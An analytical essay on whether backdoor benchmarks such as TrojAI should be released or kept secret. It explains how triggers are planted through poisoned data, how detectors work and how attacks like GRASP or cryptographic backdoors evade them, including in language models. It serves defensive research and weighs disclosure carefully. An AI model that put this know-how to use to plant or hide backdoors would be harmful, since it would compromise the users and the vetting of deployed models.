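# Open release versus secrecy in backdoor and Trojan benchmarks for neural networks

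## What a backdoor benchmark contains and what can be kept back

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. A backdoor benchmark is a collection of networks, some with backdoors and some without, on which researchers measure how well a program can tell the two apart. Researchers plant these backdoors themselves, often on a large scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) counts 19,264 networks, about half with backdoors, in the benchmarks of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

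Benchmark developers must decide how much to publish. People who build defences need backdoored networks to practise on and want to know how they were made. But the same material might help an attacker, and publishing the answer key spoils the test. "Releasing the benchmark" can therefore mean different things, depending on which parts are published and when.

### How a backdoor gets into a network

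A network that recognises traffic signs begins with arbitrary numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of labelled example images. The network learns what a stop sign looks like from these examples, not from a written rule, so anyone who alters the examples can change what it learns.

NIST's *TrojAI* (2019), a page by the US standards institute that ran the programme's tests, illustrates a backdoor with a sticky note. An attacker adds a few images of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labelled "speed limit sign". A network trained on this data classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square for a speed limit sign. If the network is used in a self-driving car, the attacker can make the car run through a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on it.

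The yellow square is the trigger, the signal in the input that sets off the backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran the experiment on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their backdoored network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. This is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. Its clean accuracy, the share of images without the trigger that it classified correctly, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on untouched data. A small picture of a bomb or a flower worked just as well as a trigger, with attack success rates of 94.2% and 93.7%. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

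Attack success rate and clean accuracy mean little separately. A network that classified every stop sign as a speed-limit sign, with or without a sticker, would have a perfect attack success rate but no backdoor. Clean accuracy should expose such a network, but an average over many classes can hide a failure in one. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) adds a third measurement, the accuracy on clean examples of the attacked class alone. For the yellow-square network this was 87.8%, compared with 89.7% for the untouched network. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, a class the attacker had not altered, fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but this barely changed the overall average.

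High clean accuracy matters to the attacker because the customer may check it before accepting a network. Gu and colleagues consider a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on her own images meets a target. The backdoored network must meet that target, and its output must differ from that of an honestly trained network on every input containing the trigger. The customer's images contain no yellow-square triggers, so her check does not test the second condition. Retraining the network for a new purpose does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs, it reached 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

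The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would set it off by accident and become suspicious. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, which an attacker has trained to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The patch already exists, and the attacker chooses when it appears.

In the research literature, attackers most often insert backdoors by altering the training data. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also describes backdoors introduced by changing a network's neurons directly, or through software libraries and hardware. TrojAI's image networks got their backdoors through the training data, as in the sticky-note case.

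### Adversarial examples and ordinary errors

A sticker can also fool a network that has no backdoor. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a finished, honestly trained network and searches for a change to the input that makes it err. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". For a stop sign, the result might be a sticker with a peculiar computed pattern, and the attacker has to use whatever pattern the search finds. With a backdoor, the attacker first chooses the sticker, which can be plain yellow, and training then makes the network respond to it.

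A backdoor and an adversarial example are hard to tell apart from inputs and outputs alone, since in both cases a patch on the image changes the answer. An ordinary error can also look like a backdoor. A badly trained network may consistently misclassify one kind of sign, and a detector may mistake the pattern for an attacker's work. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. The evaluators tried to train benchmark networks that were accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that a strong, consistent misclassification would more probably be planted, but the confusion persisted. They also found what they call natural Trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from its data without anyone intending it to, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut, but it does not count as a backdoor because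 nobody planted it.

Whether a network has a backdoor thus depends partly on its history, which a benchmark has to record in an answer label, and that label can be wrong. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, a software bug in the first TrojAI round left four of the 1,000 training networks and two of the 100 test networks labeled "poisoned" with no trigger inside. A detector that correctly called those six networks clean would have lost marks.

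### Two ways of finding a backdoor

A detector is a program that takes a network and returns the probability that it has a backdoor. Most detectors in TrojAI used either weight analysis or trigger inversion.

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a network's weights, without running the network. The detector computes statistics from the weights, such as their mean, their spread and the singular values that summarise the structure of a weight matrix, and passes them to a classifier trained on networks known to be clean or backdoored. Some of the signs are simple. A team at the University of California, San Diego, studied backdoors that send every triggered input to one target class. That class has to accept a much wider range of internal patterns than the others, and the last-layer weights leading to it tend to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect.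 Checking a network is quick once the classifier is trained, but training requires a large and varied set of labelled networks, and Reese and colleagues found that the signs are weaker in large models. The detector also gives only a probability that a network is backdoored, without a trigger to prove it.

Trigger inversion means reconstructing the trigger from the network's behaviour. For the sign network, the detector would start with clean pictures of stop signs and adjust a patch on them, using gradients (which measure how changing each pixel would change the output), until the network classified the pictures as speed-limit signs. It would then try other target classes. A planted trigger is usually easier to find than an accidental one and needs a smaller patch, so an unusually small patch that works on many pictures points to a backdoor. The search takes a lot of computation. It also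 assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, so it is less suited to a trigger that tints the whole image. Reese and colleagues judge inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, but results depended heavily on the implementation. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Purdue University's inversion detectors scored between 0.90 and 0.92 in the first four image rounds, while those of Indiana University Bloomington scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds.

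Researchers working on weight analysis need a benchmark with hundreds of labelled networks. Those working on trigger inversion can manage with fewer, but they need some idea of what a trigger may look like.

### The parts of a benchmark

In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe TrojAI's task as developing reference datasets and running a challenge on them. The datasets and challenge together involve at least eight things that an organiser could publish or keep back separately. The table lists them for an imagined benchmark built around the sticky note.

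| Part | In the sticky-note benchmark | What publishing it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion tool | Software that adds squares to sign images, changes labels and trains networks from a configuration | How to make backdoored networks in quantity |
| Trigger types | "Coloured patches on the sign" | The range of signals that the benchmark covers and, by omission, what it leaves out |
| Trigger instances | A yellow square on a stop sign, giving "speed limit" | The exact signal and its effect in one network |
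| Poisoned data | The training images, including the mislabelled stop signs | The trigger instance, the label the attacker wants and the share of altered images |
| Trained models | The sign classifiers, clean and backdoored | The weights with whatever traces a backdoor leaves in them, and working specimens of backdoored networks |
| Answer labels | "Clean" or "poisoned" for each classifier | Which networks have a backdoor; together with the models, the material for training a weight-analysis detector |
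| Test models | More classifiers of the same kind, for scoring | The networks on which the organisers will rank detectors |
| Detector code | A program that searches for suspicious patches | What the detector measures, what it assumes about triggers and what it may miss |

A trigger type includes the trigger's conditions and effects as well as its appearance. In TrojAI's image rounds, some triggers worked on every class and others only on one. Some had to be in a particular place on the sign or have a particular colour. One model could have up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class. Later rounds on object detection included triggers that made the network miss an object, and the language rounds used words and short phrases as triggers. Readers learn much less from being told that a benchmark contains "patches" than from a full description of these details.

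A benchmark's parts can be released or withheld separately. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, for example, documents the second TrojAI round, which had 1,104 training models, half of them backdoored. It lists the trigger types, which are polygons with three to twelve sides and five Instagram-style filters that recolour the whole picture. For each training model, NIST supplied the network, clean example images, the answer label and a file with the settings used to build it. For polygon triggers, it also supplied a picture of the trigger. A separate table recorded properties such as the trigger's size and colour. The 144 test models stayed sealed until the round closed, meaning that only the organisers held them and ran the submitted detectors on them.

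Publishing one part of a benchmark can reveal another. In that release, only models with a backdoor have a trigger picture, so anyone can identify them by checking whether the file exists. That is harmless in a training set with published labels, but would ruin a test set. Poisoned data also exposes the trigger. The insertion tool's code and documentation list the types of trigger it supports. For example, the software that Karra and colleagues described in March 2020 already included four of the five filters that NIST used in August. Even a model published without its label can reveal its trigger, since trigger inversion attempts to recover the trigger from the model. An organiser who wants to keep one part secret must therefore check what someone could work out from the rest.

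### Building, evading and tuning

People who object to publishing a benchmark often conflate three very different harms. Disclosure may help an attacker build a backdoor, or help one who can already build a backdoor get it past a detector. It may also lead honest developers to tune their detectors to the benchmark's test models, sometimes without noticing, so that their scores no longer predict performance on other models.

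The insertion tool would help an attacker most in building a backdoor, followed by the poisoned data, which is a worked example of the tool's output. The harm should be measured by uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the publication that he could not have done, or not as easily, without it. Backdoored models add to this harm only if somebody would use them. TrojAI's early image models classify invented traffic signs, so nobody would install one in a car, but people might use a backdoored general-purpose language model. Reese and colleagues describe the danger that someone downloads an openly available model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. A ready-made backdoored language model would save that person from having to add the backdoor. Answer labels hardly help an attacker build backdoors, since he already knows which of his own networks he has tampered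 with.

Evasion depends on other parts. The main concern is an adaptive attacker, who knows how a defence works and designs the attack against it. Detector code helps such an attacker most directly, because they can run the detector on their own network before handing it over. If the code is secret, published models and their labels may still let the attacker train a rough substitute, provided the secret detector relies on similar traces. A list of trigger types may suggest which signals the detector's developers did not work with. The insertion tool helps only indirectly, by making repeated attempts easier. The concern has some experimental support. Researchers in the TrojAI programme studied why gradient-based trigger inversion works, then used what they had learned to design GRASP, an attack that got past it. Reese and colleagues present the work as a way to improve inversion methods,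 which it may well be, but it also shows that attackers can use knowledge of a detector to avoid it.

A team that had the test models, with their answer labels and trigger instances, could fit its detector to them directly. A team that has never seen them can still tune its detector to the test by submitting it, looking at the score, changing a setting and submitting again. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent". TrojAI accepted a new submission from each team roughly every twelve hours. Because sealing the test models does not prevent this kind of tuning, the organisers kept a further sealed set, the holdout set, for comparison. A detector that does much better on the test set than on the holdout set has probably been fitted to the test.

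The harms also differ in how long they last. Test models need protection only while people are competing on them, and NIST released both the test and holdout models for download after the first round. An insertion tool stays useful to an attacker as long as people train networks in the same way, and a detector stays useful to an attacker as long as people rely on it. Nobody can recall either once it is released. Secrecy that works against tuning may also do little against attackers. NIST drew the 144 sealed models of the second round from the same distribution as the 1,104 it had published with their answers, so an attacker could study the published backdoors and would have learned almost nothing more from the sealed models.

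## Kerckhoffs's principle and when disclosure helps the defender

Cryptographers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works and to keep only the key secret. Whether this principle applies to backdoor benchmarks depends on what would count as the key and on how much defenders can do with the published details.

### From military ciphers to a mathematical assumption

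The advice dates from January 1883, when Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military field cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs applies the second requirement to the system's material parts, such as tables, codebooks and machines, while the key itself stays secret.

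Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. An army that gives a codebook to many officers may lose it in any engagement, and the French army, with rare exceptions, let only its commanders-in-chief use ciphers. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He also thought openness would make the defenders more competent, since officers who had studied code-breaking would avoid mistakes that reveal a key. He was unimpressed by the ministry's secret methods. During the Russo-Turkish war, he reports, a coded dispatch arrived on a Sunday when the head of the cipher office was away, and the minister's son, an officer, worked it out without the key in a few hours.

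Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) made the same idea a formal assumption. Shannon defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations of a message, from which the key picks one. He assumed that the enemy knows the family and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. He anticipated the objection that code-breakers often do not know what type of cipher they face, and replied that the type can then count as part of the key. He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because a designer "must expect his system to be found out eventually".

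Under their principle, designers should build systems that would survive publication, but neither author recommends publishing a system that is already weak. A detector that works only while attackers don't know about it violates the principle, and publishing its code could do damage before anyone had built a better one. Security specialists disagree about how useful such secrets are. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, argued that secrecy usually gives only a false sense of security. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, published the opposite view, that obscurity works in many cases and that people who publish flaws to force a fix often harm the public. It still advised vendors not to make secrecy their main protection.

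### What plays the part of the key

In a backdoor attack, the attacker holds the key that the defender would hold in a cipher, so the defender is in the position of the code-breaker. The insertion tool corresponds to the cipher machine and the trigger instance to the key. A defender may know that attackers put patches on training images and change the labels, but not that one particular network responds to a yellow square on a stop sign.

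*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. First, people can easily use different keys in different places, which limits the damage from losing one, while methods are hard to vary. Second, people can calculate how much work an enemy would need to guess a randomly chosen key, but they can't do this for a method.

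Trigger instances are suitable secrets under Kerckhoffs's principle. A benchmark organiser can draw a new polygon trigger for every network, so revealing one polygon exposes only the network that uses it. The insertion tool is less suitable because it is the same for every network it produces and many people need a copy to do their work, which was Kerckhoffs's objection to codebooks.

Trigger types are a middle case. Following Shannon, one can treat the type as part of the key and measure its size by the logarithm of the number of equally likely options. Suppose a benchmark has eight trigger types, and one of them is a phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Naming the type gives the defender three bits of information but leaves a million million possible phrases, or about 40 bits, so the type can be public while nearly all the uncertainty remains. TrojAI's second round had only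 five filters, so a defender who knows that the trigger is one of them has five things to try. For such triggers, publishing the type almost amounts to publishing the instance.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition close to Shannon's setting, in which entrants knew nearly everything except the key. The organisers put 1,000 backdoors into a language model, with ten trigger texts for each of 100 target outputs. Entrants received the model, all the target outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80, which served as the key. What they knew barely helped them find these triggers. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 on recall, which measures how closely the guesses match the real triggers, and sampling sentences that resembled the published triggers did about as well.

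They had much less trouble finding other texts that made the model produce the target output, although nobody had planted those texts as triggers. The comparison with ciphers fails here, because a good cipher can be decrypted only with its own key, while a backdoored network may respond to many inputs besides the planted trigger. The defender may not need a trigger at all, since weight analysis can flag a network without one. The accidental triggers also make the defender's work harder, because Maloyan and colleagues found them hard to tell from the intended ones.

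The principle also applies to detectors, but with the roles reversed, since the defender builds the detector and the attacker studies it. Most detectors have nothing that resembles a key, so by Kerckhoffs's standard a detector ought to keep working even when attackers have its code. Evasion experiments, such as those with the GRASP attack, suggest that this standard is hard to meet.

### Swire's two questions

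Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, asked how the military maxim that loose lips sink ships and the programmers' maxim that there is no security through obscurity could both be right. Swire proposed asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises.

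| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Publishing software code may lead many outsiders to look for flaws, which hackers might have found anyway, whereas an army that published a map of its minefields would help the enemy and learn little from outsiders. Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders use a system, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and no authority can order everyone to install a fix. People who download open models are in roughly this position. An intelligence agency that can give orders to its own staff is closer to the military case. IARPA is part of the intelligence community, but Reese and colleagues say its public datasets and leaderboard were meant to attract outside researchers.

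Much of Swire's explanation depends on whether an attacker can try again. Hiding a trap works well against an enemy who attacks once, but secrecy works badly for mass-market software, which a hacker can attack at home thousands of times, learning a little from each failure. Similarly, an attacker can test against a published detector as often as he likes. If a company keeps a detector on its own machines and uses it once on each delivered network, an attacker has far fewer chances to learn. Swire's model therefore gives some support to keeping a working detector private, even if the benchmark behind it is public.

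Barry Fitzgerald (2004), replying to the draft on the Full Disclosure mailing list, said that Swire had oversimplified both camps. He said that free-software advocates want access to programs that people distribute to them, and have never demanded that a company reveal its private modifications. The military eventually declassifies its secrets and uses a good deal of public technology. Fitzgerald argued that much of the supposed conflict disappears when one compares similar cases. Similarly, in benchmarks, a user has a stronger claim to know about a model he is about to install than to see an organiser's sealed test models.

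Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to treating physical and computer security alike, because people notice when a chair goes missing but may not notice when a hacker enters their computer. This difference matters even more for backdoors. If a sticker on a stop sign triggers a backdoor that makes a car run the sign, the driver may never find out that the sticker was the reason. Defenders therefore learn little from successful attacks and need examples from elsewhere, such as a benchmark.

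The ratings in Swire's model are also only "high" and "low". Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but argued that estimating how much an attacker learns from each attempt is much harder than Swire allowed. CITP's post objected that the slogan about obscurity was advice about which secrets to rely on, not a demand to disclose everything. That seems right, and it makes Kerckhoffs and Swire complementary for a benchmark. Kerckhoffs's principle helps an organiser choose which parts would make durable secrets, and Swire's questions help the organiser decide whether keeping a given part secret is worth the loss to defenders.

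### Shevlane and Dafoe on flaws that nobody can patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness too readily from computer security. Their paper followed OpenAI's decision to delay the release of its text generator GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Grover's developers, who had built the model to generate fake news, responded to such fears by arguing that attackers could build their own models anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that obscurity does not work. All three arguments are familiar from disputes over software flaws.

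Disclosing a software flaw often helps because the maker can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many AI misuses exploit something nobody can repair in this way. When criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, they exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which society cannot easily give up. Detection may not help either, since catching fake voices might require monitoring everyone's calls. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

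In this framework, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers gain most if they have the skill to apply its content but not to discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This zone differs for each part of a release. Code mainly helps less skilled attackers, because skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper, while trained models help those who cannot afford the computing. An insertion tool and a set of backdoored networks may therefore help different attackers.

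Richard Socher of Salesforce drew the opposite conclusion from the same dangers, arguing that researchers need access to such models to expose and guard against malicious uses. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should not excuse publishing something because somebody else soon will, and should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. This advice is reasonable for a field setting its norms, but less helpful to an organiser whose tool differs little from several already online, since those would remain available even if the organiser withheld the new one.

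The argument about patching also fits backdoors imperfectly. A customer who learns that a network has a backdoor can discard the file and get another network. But there may be no good replacement, and repairing a network is much harder than patching a program. Reese and colleagues call complete removal without damage to normal performance an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be sure that a treated network is clean. The value of disclosure therefore depends heavily on detection, at least where a replacement is available.

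Shevlane and Dafoe compare only the effects on misuse and deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing science, so a disclosure that slightly increases misuse on balance might still be worthwhile.

### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how much detection has to improve. Let harm be the number of attempted attacks times the chance that each escapes detection. Before publication, there are 10 attempts, and detectors catch 40% of them, so the harm is 10 × 0.60 = 6.0. Publication makes attacks a little easier, so attempts rise to 11.

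| | Attempts | Share detected | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 10 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Published, and detectors improve a lot | 11 | 55% | 4.95 |
| Published, and detectors barely improve | 11 | 42% | 6.38 |

The break-even point is the detection rate *d* at which harm stays at 6.0. Setting 11 × (1 − *d*) = 6 gives *d* = 1 − 6/11, or about 45%. Publication reduces harm only if it raises the detection rate above that level.

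If publication increases attack attempts by a fraction *g*, the share of attacks that escape detection must fall to 1/(1 + *g*) of its former value to keep the number of successful attacks the same. With 10% more attempts, it must fall by one eleventh, so detectors that caught 90% of attacks would need to catch about 91%. The required gain in percentage points also depends on the starting detection rate. If publication doubled the attempts, detectors that caught 40% would need to catch 70%.

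A better detector also has to reach the people who need it. Suppose that only half of all users scan their models, so that detectors with a success rate of 40% catch 20% of attacks overall. Harm before publication is then 10 × 0.80 = 8.0. If publication improves the detectors to 55%, they catch 27.5% overall, and harm is 11 × 0.725 = 7.975. The large improvement in the table now barely offsets one extra attempt. Swire treats the spread of defences as a separate condition, as do Shevlane and Dafoe, and the arithmetic supports this.

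The rise in attempts is a guess, and the closest evidence concerns software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed to a limited circle. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. It did not change the total volume of attacks, but they came earlier in the life of a flaw. A formula that only counts attempts would leave out this change in timing, although an early attack can do more damage if the defence is not ready. The formula also leaves out false alarms and gives every successful attack the same weight.

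### The Consumer Reports viruses

Antivirus companies had a similar argument in 2006 over creating threats for a test. The American magazine *Consumer Reports* had some 5,500 new variants of known viruses made to test how well antivirus programs coped with new viruses. A test with old viruses mostly measures how complete a company's list of known viruses is. Real attackers keep producing variants, so the magazine's readers also needed to know how well the programs handled viruses that weren't on the list.

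People in the antivirus industry, including researchers at McAfee, objected that nobody should create new viruses for a test, since they might escape and there were already plenty in circulation. Testers could instead try an antivirus program that hadn't been updated for some months on viruses that had appeared since. Critics also doubted that laboratory variants resembled what criminals would write.

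The industry's alternative works well where real specimens are plentiful, but backdoor researchers cannot easily use it because they have no steady supply of networks that real attackers have tampered with and other people have identified. The danger of escape is also smaller, because a backdoored sign classifier does not copy itself between computers. The doubt about realism applies fully to backdoor benchmarks. The magazine could run its test without publishing its variants, so someone can accept its case for making them and still oppose releasing them.

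### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

The break-even calculation depends on defenders being able to use knowledge to improve detection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that sometimes they cannot. Their example is a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret backdoor key, which lets it get any loan approved by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

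Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. They proved two kinds of result under different assumptions.

One backdoor construction applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. If nobody can forge the signatures, a customer who can only submit inputs and see the answers will not find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Even if she sees some triggered inputs, she cannot make new ones. The guarantee does not cover a customer who can read the classifier's code.

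The other result does cover the customer, even if she has the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple learning methods. One is random Fourier features, in which the trainer fits a classifier on top of randomly drawn functions of the input, and the other is a type of network with one hidden layer and random weights. The dishonest company uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. To spot the tampering, the customer would have to find a faint pattern in numbers that look random. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm solves two such problems, Continuous Learning With Errors for the Fourier method and sparse principal component analysis for the network. Cryptographers believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

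Goldwasser and colleagues published their whole method, and their theorem holds even against a defender who has read it. She lacks only the key, which the method does not help her find, so Kerckhoffs's principle benefits the attacker here. An efficient detector that flagged 40% of these backdoored classifiers would also flag almost exactly 40% of honest ones, and studying the insertion tool could not help the defender tell them apart. In the example above, detection would therefore stay at 40% while attempts rose to 11, and harm would grow to 6.6.

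This does not apply to every backdoor. TrojAI's image networks got their backdoors from poisoned training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that such backdoors would probably not be undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a related limit for backdoors in which the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A training procedure that gets this rule into a network has, in effect, learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same procedure and as many labelled examples can learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning.

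Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the key was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. Knowing the method helps the defender here, but only if she has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a benchmark can supply and a real attacker will not. Kaneko's theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

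If detection is impossible, defenders can still try to make a backdoor harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers for training herself and demand proof that the company ran the training correctly. This works when the company provides only computing power, but is much harder to arrange when it also provides the expertise. Further training by the customer is less promising, because they showed that the signature-based backdoors can survive it. She can also add random noise to each input before classifying it, which may destroy the attacker's small change, but she needs to know roughly how large that change can be. An attacker who knows the amount and kind of noise she will add can prepare a trigger that withstands it, so she has good reason to keep these details secret.

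Goldwasser and three other researchers took the idea further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). Suppose that the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that the answer for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their answers. The defender can split a suspicious input into two parts that each look random, run the network on each part and add the results. The network never receives the whole input, so the trigger does not reach it. By repeating this with different splits and combining the answers, the defender can also correct for occasional errors. The defender can do all this without detecting the backdoor or looking inside the network, but must know that the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and it is hard to see what that structure would be for photographs of traffic signs.

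## Does publishing the insertion tool help an attacker?

Of all the parts of a benchmark, the insertion tool looks the most dangerous to publish. Anyone who wants to withhold it for that reason has to defend four claims:

1. Some people who want to plant a backdoor lack the skill to do it.
2. The tool would make up for the missing skill.
3. Skill is what holds these people back, so with the tool they could carry out an attack.
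4. They have no other way to get the same help.

All four conditions have to be true of the same person. The tool only saves a skilled attacker time, and it doesn't help an unskilled one without a way to get a network or training data to a victim. The uplift therefore depends on how many people lack the skill but have everything else. There may be few of them, because skill and opportunity tend to go together. For example, engineers who can alter a company's training data usually know how to train a network.

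### The TrojAI software framework

The TrojAI software framework, the insertion tool that Karra and colleagues published in 2020, is a set of open-source Python programs in two modules. The data module makes the poisoned examples. The user picks pieces, such as the outline of a traffic sign and a Post-it note, chooses how to rotate, resize or recolour them, and merges them into images. The module can also insert sentences into text. A list records each example's true label, its training label and whether it has a trigger. The model module reads this list and trains as many networks as the user wants, on one machine or a computing cluster.

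The framework came with example scripts for handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. It can also put backdoors into agents that learn by trial and error. Karra and colleagues trained an agent to play a boxing video game, with a trigger that shifted the numbers describing the state of the game. The agent's average reward was 52 in normal games and −63 in games with the trigger.

Karra and colleagues built the framework because researchers knew little about what it takes to insert a backdoor, such as how much of the data an attacker must poison. Published results were also hard to replicate, since each group poisoned data and trained networks in its own way. A common tool would let researchers reproduce one another's attacks and test a detector on many kinds of backdoor. This is a good reason to publish the tool, but the difficulty of replication is also a reason to withhold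 it. If people struggled to reproduce attacks from the papers, working code gives them help that the papers did not.

The framework was designed for work like its first large experiment. Karra and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to train networks to read a 4 as a 5 when the trigger was present. They varied the share of poisoned examples (six levels, from 5% to 50%), the trigger pattern (two options), whether the trigger's position was fixed, whether it was rotated, and the number of examples processed between weight updates (three values). They trained 15 networks for each of the 144 configurations, or 2,160 in all.

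A network was kept only if it reached 95% accuracy on ordinary images and gave the attacker's answer on at least 95% of triggered ones. Nearly all networks passed when the trigger was in a fixed position. When the position varied and the share of poisoned examples was high, most failed, and in some configurations only two of the 15 passed. So insertion can fail even with a purpose-built tool on one of the easiest image tasks.

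Karra and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion detector from 2019, on the networks that had passed. It flagged about 18% of them, with rates of 20.6% for one trigger pattern and 13.2% for the other. The low rate mainly reflects the weakness of Neural Cleanse on such networks rather than the framework's ability to produce backdoors that are hard to detect, since nobody had tried to hide these ones. The experiment also included no clean networks, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 18%. An attacker might find the figure encouraging, but he could read it in the paper without running the code.

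A benchmark developer needs much more from an insertion tool than an attacker does. TrojAI's organisers needed thousands of networks with varied triggers and a record of how they had made each one. Besides the 19,264 networks in the benchmarks, Reese and colleagues count 28,235 left over, which were either surplus or not accurate enough to release. One language round in March 2021 used 2,664 networks and left 15,464 unused. An attacker needs only one network that works against one victim. Much of the framework provides volume, variety and record-keeping, which are of little use to him, so he would need only a small part of the code.

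Automation could still help an attacker who doesn't know which settings will work, because he could train networks with many different settings and keep the best one. This takes little computing power for a digit classifier but a lot for a large language model.

Karra and colleagues also planned to add insertion methods "designed to evade detection", citing two papers from 2018 and 2019 that had already described such methods. Defenders need these methods in a benchmark, because a detector that has only faced easy backdoors will look better than it is. But they change the balance. Code for ordinary insertion saves an attacker work that he could probably do himself. Code for evasion saves him the harder work of understanding a detector well enough to defeat it. Other researchers had published the ideas, but an attacker with only a description still has to make the method work. An organiser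 who is happy to publish the basic tool should therefore consider evasion methods separately. (An attacker may also learn something about evasion from a benchmark's trigger types, but he doesn't need the tool for that.)

### How easy insertion already was

Three years before the framework appeared, Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in digit classifiers, using one bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. In every case, the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For some attacks, the researchers had to adjust the training settings before training would converge, an adjustment that takes only the ordinary skill of someone who trains networks.

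Staff at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the framework, also thought insertion was easy. In a 2020 press release, *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, research manager Mike Wolmetz described a 2019 experiment in which one researcher trained a backdoor into the laboratory's copy of a popular network "in a matter of hours". The network then classified people wearing the trigger as teddy bears. Wolmetz called the problem very asymmetric because backdoors are easy to insert and often impossible to detect.

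This is an anecdote about an expert who had his own copy of the network and colleagues working on the same problem. He didn't need the published tool, but a novice might have needed it.

More recent evidence suggests that a simple backdoor doesn't require deep learning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors on two image collections that beginners often practise on, one of digits and one of clothing. The classifiers included older methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in every test, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points.

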